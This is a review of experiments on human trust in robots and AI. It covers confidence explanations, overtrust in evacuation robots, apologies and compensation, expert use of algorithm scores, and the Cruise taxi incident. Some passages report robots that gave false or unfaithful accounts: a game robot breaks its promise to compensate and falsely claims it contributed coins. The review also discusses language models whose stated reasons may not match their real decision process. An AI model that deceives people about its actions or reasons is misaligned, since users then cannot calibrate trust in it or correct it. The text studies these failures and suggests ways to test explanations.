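| Trust in the robot's ability (1–7) | 4.31 | 4.28 | 6.07 | 6.15 |
| Felt understanding (1–7) | 3.66 | 4.46 | 5.71 | 5.51 |
| Decisions that followed the robot | 74.2% | 77.0% | 81.5% | 84.6% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 91.9% |
| Successful missions | 52.2% | 43.0% | 93.7% | 97.0% |

The explanations look harmful by the trust ratings alone. Without them, people sensibly trusted the perfect robot more than the faulty one, rating them 6.39 and 4.31. When both robots stated their confidence, the ratings were 6.18 and 6.15, so people trusted the faulty robot, whose mistakes could get them killed, about as much as the perfect one.

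According to Wang and colleagues, the faulty robot was wrong about 16.7 percent of the time, so people who always obeyed it would have made the right decision about 83 percent of the time. People who heard the robot's confidence did better than that, which is possible only if they rejected some of its mistakes. People who heard no explanation did worse than if they had always obeyed.

The figures allow a rough estimate of how often people followed the robot when it was right and when it was wrong. A decision is correct if the person follows good advice or rejects bad advice, so

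followed = good advice followed + bad advice followed

correct = good advice followed + (all bad advice − bad advice followed)

Adding the two equations and rearranging gives

good advice followed = (followed + correct − all bad advice) ÷ 2

People who heard no explanation followed good advice in (74.2 + 71.9 − 16.7) ÷ 2 = 64.7 percent of all decisions. The advice was good in 83.3 percent of decisions, so they followed about 78 percent of the good advice. The same method gives the other estimates.

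| Explanation | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 57% |
| Two sensors | 81% | 59% |
| Three sensors | 91% | 34% |
| Confidence | 96% | 28% |

These estimates assume that the robot was wrong equally often in every group, which may not be quite true because failed teams had to start again. But the useful explanations made people follow more of the robot's good advice and much less of its bad advice, which means their trust was better calibrated. The overall rate at which people obeyed the robot would not have shown this, because it differed only slightly between groups and the differences were not statistically significant.

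The high trust ratings may also be more reasonable than they seem. A robot that reports its uncertainty is more useful than one that makes the same mistakes without warning. Someone who rates it 6 out of 7 may trust its statements of confidence even if she would not follow every recommendation.

The report from two sensors shows how an explanation can be true and still useless. A robot whose camera misses gunmen would truthfully report that its camera had detected none. With only the camera report, people could work out that the camera was faulty, but they could not tell whether a particular building was safe. With the microphone report as well, they could notice when the camera showed nothing despite a hostile conversation inside. In their first analysis, Wang and colleagues found that the two-sensor report made people feel they understood the robot better but did not improve their decisions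 or their trust.

People who heard the confidence statements also wrongly felt that they understood how the robot made decisions, when the statements gave only a percentage. They could decide well when to ignore the robot, but they could not have told a technician which part to repair.

All 18 people excluded from the experiment for incomplete data had been in groups that received explanations. If people dropped out because they found the explanations tiresome, the results would make the explanations look somewhat more helpful than they were.

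### Following a robot that has already got lost

The confidence statements worked because they differed between good and bad advice. A reason can still persuade people even if the robot gives the same one when it is wrong. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues tested five versions of a robot's invitation, from no message to an informative one, in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*.

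A robot first led each participant to a meeting room by a route that circled some office cubicles in a figure of eight. Then an alarm went off, and the robot pointed one way while the crowd ran the other.

| The robot's message | Share who followed the robot |
|---|---|
| No message | 12% |
| A request to follow it | 22% |
| The request, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
| The request, "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
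| The request, "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

The researchers tested an empty reason for following the robot, that it is a robot, because earlier research on people had found that requests with an empty reason gained more compliance. Here, the empty reason did not attract significantly more followers than silence and did barely better than a request with no reason, so the experiment gives only weak support to the idea that any explanation will do. The last two messages did significantly better than silence, although the silent group came from an earlier experiment.

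The most persuasive message is the more worrying one because the robot had just navigated the building badly and offered no evidence that it knew the closest exit. The two exits were in fact equally far away. More than two fifths of the participants still followed the robot, which could have been fatal if there had been a fire on its side of the building.

A longer explanation did not help in a second experiment. Some participants read that the robot knew where the emergency was, had learnt all the exits and could use its camera to find an unblocked one. About 39 percent of them followed the robot, compared with 42 percent of those who read the short message, and they took about seven seconds longer to get out.

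### Apologies, denials and offers to make amends

Nagy, Khavas and colleagues (2025), in *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes*, used an online game to compare five ways a robot can respond after letting someone down: explanation, apology, denial, compensation and silence. Compensation was the most effective. It raised trust and people's willingness to work with the robot again, and made them less uncomfortable.

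Nagy's master's thesis, *Trust in human-robot collaboration* (2023), describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Each player searches a maze for gold coins while a robot called Pepper searches elsewhere. After each of seven rounds, the player and Pepper each decide whether to share their coins with the team or keep them, without seeing the other's choice. If both share, the game multiplies their coins together, but if only one shares, the one who shared gets nothing.

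Pepper cooperates for three rounds. In the other four it either finds no coins, a failure of ability, or finds plenty and keeps them, a failure of integrity. It then sends one kind of message or none. Nagy had first asked 20 other people to rate possible messages, to make sure that an apology, for instance, didn't come across as an excuse.

| Strategy | Example of a message |
|---|---|
| Apology | "My apologies for being a bad teammate. I am truly sorry." |
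| Denial | "This wasn't my fault. The game must be broken." |
| Explanation, after finding no coins | "my sensor was not working properly" |
| Explanation, after keeping the coins | "I wanted to keep them for myself" |
| Compensation | A promise to play better next time and bring the team extra coins |

The second explanation has the same problem as the choice in the explosives study, but to a greater degree, because it tells the player that her partner is selfish, which she might otherwise have doubted. This makes the comparison between strategies a little unfair to explanation. A robot can apologise for almost anything in the same words, but the effect of an honest explanation depends on what the robot has to admit. Researchers who test how well explanation repairs trust therefore have to choose which reason the robot gives.

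Players rated the robot more highly when it offered compensation, even though it does not seem to have paid any. According to the schedule in the thesis, it contributed nothing in every remaining round, whatever it had promised. Perhaps players took the offer as a sign that the robot recognised what it owed them. But if trust should depend on how a partner behaves, their trust was misplaced. A longer game might show whether it survives more broken promises.

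People reacted more strongly to selfishness than to failure, although a player who shared her coins earned nothing for the round whether Pepper had kept its coins or found none. Among players who received no message, 17 of 28 kept their own coins in the last round if Pepper had been selfish, compared with 5 of 23 if it had been failing to find any. The thesis reports no significant difference in these choices, but its test compared one percentage per round, including the rounds before Pepper misbehaved. A direct comparison of the last round gives fairly strong evidence of a difference (p ≈ 0.005), and the gap was slightly larger in the round before.

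In the explosives study, a partner's priorities affected ratings of benevolence, but participants had to keep following. Players in this game could withdraw their cooperation, and many did. The game had no human teammate, so it does not show whether people punish a selfish robot more than a selfish person.

Denial is harder to assess. *Would You Trust Me Now?*, a laboratory study by Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf, found that denial caused more discomfort than apology or compensation, whether the robot had failed in ability or in integrity. Yet in the model of delivery robots, high trust was most likely to survive when the robot denied its mistake. People can feel uneasy about a robot that blames something else and still partly believe it. Denial also works best when nobody can check it, which makes it a poor basis for trust in a robot that will fail again.

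### Whether the stated reason is the real one

Participants in most of these experiments could not check whether the reason they heard was true, and often it was not. Pepper told players that it had contributed coins when it had not. In the explosives study, an experimenter was steering the partner and the explosion was scripted, so the partner had neither a weak sensor nor a preference for speed. The changes in trust show how people respond to a reason they believe, and people would presumably respond the same way to a convincing false one.

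The robots that searched buildings, by contrast, chose their recommendations with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model for acting when some facts are hidden. The model assigns a probability to each hidden fact, such as whether there are gunmen inside, and a value to each outcome. The robot picks the recommendation with the highest expected value. To explain itself, it puts numbers from the same model into prepared sentences. If it reports that it is 78 percent confident, that is the probability it used to make the decision.

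An explanation of this kind can still mislead people about the world. If the robot's estimate of its camera's accuracy is too high, it will report too much confidence, even though the report faithfully describes its judgement.

The same model also includes how much weight the robot gives to saving time and to keeping its teammate alive. Wang and colleagues point out that a robot that gives little weight to its teammate's health may let her enter dangerous buildings to finish sooner. The robot could tell her this before the mission, as Kox and colleagues recommend. The building-search experiments did not test this, because their explanations covered only the robot's ability.

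Nothing built into a language model ensures that its stated reasons match what produced its decision. The model writes its explanation the same way it writes its answer, and the explanation can sound sensible without describing what produced the answer. One way to test a stated reason is to change the fact it cites. Suppose a model recommends rejecting a job applicant and cites her lack of experience. If it still recommends rejection when the application lists ten more years of experience, that reason was at best incomplete. If the recommendation changes when only her name is changed, the explanation left out something that mattered. A recruiter who reads a single recommendation can't make these comparisons, and so may find a false reason as persuasive as a true one.

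## Physical robots and systems in use

Players in the river mission had to follow the robot whatever they thought of it. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), people could choose whether to follow a physical robot in a real building with artificial smoke in the hallway.

### A smoke alarm and a robot that had lost its way

Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes how researchers recruited 42 volunteers, most of them college students, without telling them what the study was about. Each volunteer followed a brightly coloured robot, labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" and steered by a hidden researcher, to a conference room. The robot led some volunteers straight there, but with others it first went into the wrong room and circled twice.

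While the volunteer read a magazine article with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot stood outside, lit up in red and pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked a different way out, the door the volunteer had come in through.

In the main experiment, all 26 volunteers followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it get lost a few minutes earlier. The researchers had expected those 13 to refuse. With a group that small, the true rate of following could be as low as about 75 percent, but even that would be far higher than they predicted.

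The other 16 volunteers took part in smaller tests of different failures. For several of them, the robot stopped on the way to the room and an experimenter said it had broken down. In another test, the robot pointed to a dark room with furniture blocking the way, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in. Robinette told R&D World 37 of the 42 volunteers followed the robot, two waited beside it for instructions and three left by the marked exit. Since everyone in the main experiment followed the robot, all five exceptions must come from the smaller tests. Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018), in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, count one more person who stayed with the robot.

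The same group's online experiments gave very different results. When a robot guided people badly through a virtual maze, Robinette and Wagner found that about half reported less trust in it. Reported trust correlated strongly with whether people chose to use the robot (0.745). The group later ran an online version of the office scenario, in which a robot gets lost on the way to a meeting room and then offers to lead the way out in an emergency. Trust and willingness to follow both fell sharply, whereas people had still followed the physical robot after much the same events.

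The physical robot may not be the only reason for the difference. In the simulated evacuation by Nayyar and colleagues, where few people followed a silent robot, a crowd was running the other way. The volunteers in the real building had no crowd to follow.

### Following without trusting

Wagner and colleagues describe the decision to follow a robot as a judgement of risk. In simplified form,

risk = probability that the robot lets the person down × what she would then lose

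A person follows the robot if the risk is below the level she is willing to accept. Seeing the robot get lost should raise the probability of a loss, and a fire makes the possible loss very large, so the model predicted that these volunteers would find their own way out.

They may not have done so because they saw little risk. Several dismissed the danger as part of the experiment, and others saw and smelt the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger. Most had noticed the robot's earlier mistake, but they may have thought that getting lost on the way to a meeting was weak evidence of how well it could lead an evacuation.

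Another possibility is that the participants never compared their options. Many did not notice the exit sign and looked almost entirely at the robot. Under Wagner and colleagues' definition, someone who does not realise she has an alternative is not deciding to trust. The researchers also suggest that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. *The Development of Overtrust* adds that people in danger may be glad to hand over responsibility for the decision.

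People can also follow a robot they distrust because, as with the route planner, the alternative seems worse. A volunteer who doubts the robot will still follow it if she trusts herself even less to find a way through the smoke. Pointing out the exit sign could change her decision without lowering her trust in the robot.

In the online mazes, people seem to have relied on a robot guide more than they trusted it. When they could earn a dollar for getting out quickly, many reported that they had lost trust in a bad guide but kept using it because they thought it was better than no guide. The share who used the robot fell by 30 percent after a bad first round, and by 50 percent when the researchers described the task as an emergency in which slow players would die. People's behaviour matched their stated trust more closely in the emergency version.

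Asking people afterwards does not settle whether they trusted the robot. In the real building, 81 percent indicated that following the robot meant they trusted it, but they may have inferred their trust from having just followed it.

Wagner and colleagues also describe a clearer example, in which other researchers sent a robot to the locked doors of a student residence to ask people to let it in. Of the 15 people who identified it as a possible bomb threat, 13 let it in anyway. It would be odd to call that trust, since they may have just found it awkward to refuse.

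A robot's presence in the room may make refusal harder. In an experiment by Bainbridge and colleagues, people were willing to throw books in the rubbish when a robot beside them told them to, but not when it gave the instruction by video from another room. The consumer studies found less favourable responses to AI with a body, but the findings are compatible because people can obey a robot without liking it.

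The smoke experiment shows that people can keep relying on a machine even after noticing that it has failed. It does not show that people trust robots more than they trust other people, because none of the volunteers had a human guide. They might have been just as willing to follow a person in a fire warden's jacket who had got lost on the way to the meeting.

### The same mistake by a person and a robot

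*Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration* (Guo, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, includes a human partner for comparison, which most robot experiments lack. Participants built figures from coloured blocks by following spoken instructions from either a person secretly working with Guo or a humanlike robot called Navel. They sat back to back with their teammate and saw the correct figure only after they had finished, so they had to rely on what they heard.

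The task had three rounds, with a trust questionnaire after each.

1. The teammate gives correct instructions.
2. The teammate gives a wrong instruction, so the figure comes out wrong. It then admits that it probably misread the picture.
3. The teammate apologises, explains the mistake in detail and promises to be more careful. It then gives correct instructions again.

Participants trusted the robot less than the human after the first round, but after the mistake, trust in the human fell more than trust in the robot. By the end, trust in the robot had returned to its starting level, while trust in the human was still slightly below where it began.

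People trusted the robot less than the human teammate at the start, and their trust in it fell less. Both findings contradict the near-perfection theory. The smaller fall also conflicts with the loan study, in which ratings of the model fell further than ratings of the analyst. The explosives study found no difference between a human and a robot. The size of the fall may depend on the initial level of trust, since people trusted the human teammate more at first and that trust could fall further.

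Some of that initial advantage may have come from the choice of human teammates, who were Guo's sister and friends. Guo also found many of the participants through friends' social circles. Guo tried to avoid pairing people who knew each other, but a friendly student in the same room may still inspire more goodwill than a stranger would. A mistake could then reduce trust in that student more than it would reduce trust in a stranger.

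The teammate also explained the mistake, admitting to misreading the picture before participants rated their trust, because Guo wanted them to know that the error was not their own. This admission may have helped the robot more than the human, since anyone can imagine misreading a picture, but people may not know why a robot gave a wrong instruction until it tells them. If half of the participants had heard no admission, the experiment would have come close to the four-group design needed to compare unexplained acts by people and machines.

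It is also unclear how much the apology helped. Participants rated their trust again only after a third round in which the teammate made no mistakes, and that success alone might have restored their trust.

On the questionnaire, ratings of the robot's benevolence rose over the session, so the gap between robot and human narrowed. Competence ratings fell and recovered in much the same way for both. Willingness to rely on the robot also returned to its starting level, but the gap with the human on this measure widened again in the last round. Participants seem to have warmed to the robot without becoming as willing to depend on it as on a person.

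### Looking away from a robot

In *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, Stephanie Rosenthal and Elizabeth Carter asked 60 people to supervise a small robot while playing the video game Snake, which they could not pause. The robot crossed a map about a metre wide, and participants had to press a button whenever it entered certain squares, such as the comets on a map of space.

Half the participants also heard that the robot was programmed to avoid the forbidden squares. Each participant supervised three journeys. The robot entered a forbidden square early in one and late in another, and made no error in the remaining one.

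The researchers inferred how long people left the robot unwatched from how they played the game, rather than timing it directly. They counted key presses and lost games in 20-second periods around the moments when the robot might go wrong, because somebody who keeps steering the snake is probably not looking at the robot.

On the first two journeys, people who had received the explanation concentrated more on the game than those who had not. By the third journey, the difference had disappeared. Rosenthal and Carter think everyone had by then learnt how the robot behaved. That is plausible, but all participants saw the maps in the same order, so something about the last map could also be responsible.

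People became more watchful when the robot was making an error, paying less attention to the game, but their trust ratings in the questionnaires after each journey were no lower when there had been errors. In the smoke experiment, by contrast, people behaved as if they trusted a robot that they had reason to doubt. Trust ratings can therefore be higher or lower than people's behaviour suggests.

Watching a robot less closely is not always an improvement. The explanation told people that the robot would avoid the comets, but it entered a forbidden square in two of the three journeys. People who relaxed because of the explanation were trusting an unreliable description. In a factory or a hospital, where a missed error could injure someone, a supervisor might do better to stay a little suspicious until she has seen the robot work.

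### Blaming a colleague for what a robot did

Participants in experiments usually know who did what, but people at work may not. *Blaming yourself, your partner, or an unexpected event* (Hsiung, León and colleagues, 2023) recounts a field observation of an autonomous delivery robot in a hospital. When the robot behaved inexplicably or made errors, nurses blamed co-workers for disturbing it.

Here the robot's unexplained acts damaged trust between people. A questionnaire about the robot might have shown no change, because the nurses blamed their colleagues instead. Some of them may have been right, since a colleague who leaves a trolley in a corridor can easily block a robot. But because the robot gave no reason, a nurse could not tell whether the cause was a blocked corridor or a software fault.

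Muir argued in 1987 that people tend to attribute a machine's unpredictable behaviour to the machine even when its surroundings are the main cause. The nurses did the reverse, perhaps because they had seen the robot complete so many deliveries that a fault seemed unlikely. By the reasoning in the earlier calculation, a long record of success makes another cause more probable, and the most obvious one was a colleague.

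A short message such as "the corridor is blocked by a bed" would help in such cases, even if nobody's trust in the robot was at risk, because it could clear a colleague who had been wrongly blamed. A false message would be worse than silence because it would seem to support the accusation.

The observation shows that people can misdirect blame in this way, but not how often they do. It also comes from one workplace, and staff at hospitals where people get on better might react differently.

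Hsiung and colleagues then tested the effect of surprise on trust with 55 people. Each participant worked with another person to balance a weighted box and carry it along a set path. Participants who experienced a surprising event on the way trusted their partner more than those who did not. When the task went badly, participants who had no surprise tended to blame themselves, while those who had one did not single out themselves, their partner or the event for blame.

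A surprise therefore need not lower trust. Coping with one together may even bring two people closer, if neither seems to have caused it. But all the partners carrying boxes were human, and people may not feel the same companionship when they steady a load with a robot.

### Admissions officers and a score from 1 to 10

Professional decision-makers can read an algorithm's output and ignore it. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) measured how much such output affects decisions in practice, using an experiment with 19,545 real applications to a highly selective American university.

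Admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application. The score came from a model that used the university's past decisions to predict how likely it was to admit the applicant. The researchers had trained two models on slightly different years of records. The models had similar overall accuracy but gave different scores to 73 percent of applicants. For each applicant, the researchers chose at random which model's score the officers saw.

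The officers saw only one score at a time and did not know which model had produced it. The "algorithmic uncertainty" in the paper's title is the disagreement between the two models. The experiment tests whether an arbitrary difference in the score affects decisions. It does not test how experts would react to a warning that the score is uncertain, or to a range such as "between 5 and 8".

The two scores differed for 14,305 applicants. The university admitted about 4.4 percent of these applicants when officers saw the higher score and about 4.0 percent when they saw the lower one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points was not significant (p = 0.21), and it did not grow steadily as the gap between the scores widened.

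Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions were largely unaffected. The 95 percent confidence interval rules out an effect much larger than one percentage point. But so few people got in that a rise of one point, from 4 to 5 percent, would improve an applicant's chances by a quarter. The experiment therefore rules out the possibility that officers simply obeyed the score, but not that the score had a modest influence, which could matter a good deal to some applicants.

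The result does not establish that the officers distrusted the score. Lee and colleagues point out that the officers may have given it little weight, or may have taken it seriously while ignoring small differences. The university had presented it only as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, and the officers also had essays and recommendation letters to read. Nobody saw a score from a human assessor, so the officers might have treated a colleague's score the same way.

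Lee and colleagues review research in other workplaces, where reactions varied. Workers on a child welfare hotline responded as people with calibrated trust should. They were less likely to follow a tool's recommendation when the score on the screen was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Judges in Virginia gave longer sentences to people with higher risk scores, but used the scores less over time. In Kentucky, judges were more likely to override a recommendation in favour of harsher bail conditions if the defendant was Black.

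The Kentucky case shows why rejecting an algorithm is not in itself a sign of good judgement. An expert who overrides a machine may have noticed something it missed, or may be acting on prejudice. How often experts disagree with a system doesn't show which of these is the reason.

### A driverless taxi and an incomplete account

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over while she was trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

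Another driver's collision led to the first impact, but the taxi made the second movement on its own, which is much harder to understand. People would expect a human driver who had just hit somebody to stay put and look. When Cruise recalled its software that November, it said the system had mistaken the collision for a side impact and had therefore tried to pull over.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October, citing safety and misrepresentation. The department said Cruise had shown officials a video that ended when the taxi first stopped, and that they learnt about the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video. In 2024 it agreed to pay the federal road safety regulator a $1.5 million penalty over incomplete crash reports. It also admitted, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, that it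 had submitted a false report.

A San Francisco resident who trusted driverless taxis less that winter could have had several reasons. The taxi had injured someone, and for weeks the public had no explanation of why it had moved again. The collision was constantly in the news. The company had also given regulators an incomplete account, which was a failure of integrity by people rather than the car. All of this happened within a few weeks, so researchers could not tell from a fall in trust how much each had contributed.

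Passenger numbers also cannot show whether people would have kept riding, because Cruise stopped all its driverless services days after the suspension.

Researchers could survey people about each cause separately, but the answers would depend heavily on the wording. Someone who says she would be afraid in a driverless car may also be afraid when a stranger drives. To compare the two, researchers have to ask the same people about both and specify whether the human driver is average, a professional or the respondent herself. Most people presumably feel safest when they drive themselves. Even with these details specified, a respondent might be judging the company that operates the driverless car.

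Companies that provide AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, could learn more from their own records, which can show whether users delegate again after an agent does something unexpected. Unlike the players in the river mission, these users would be free to leave. A fall in use could have several causes, including the inconvenience of correcting the agent's work. But a company could choose at random which users receive a reason for the same unexpected act, and compare how often the two groups delegate again.
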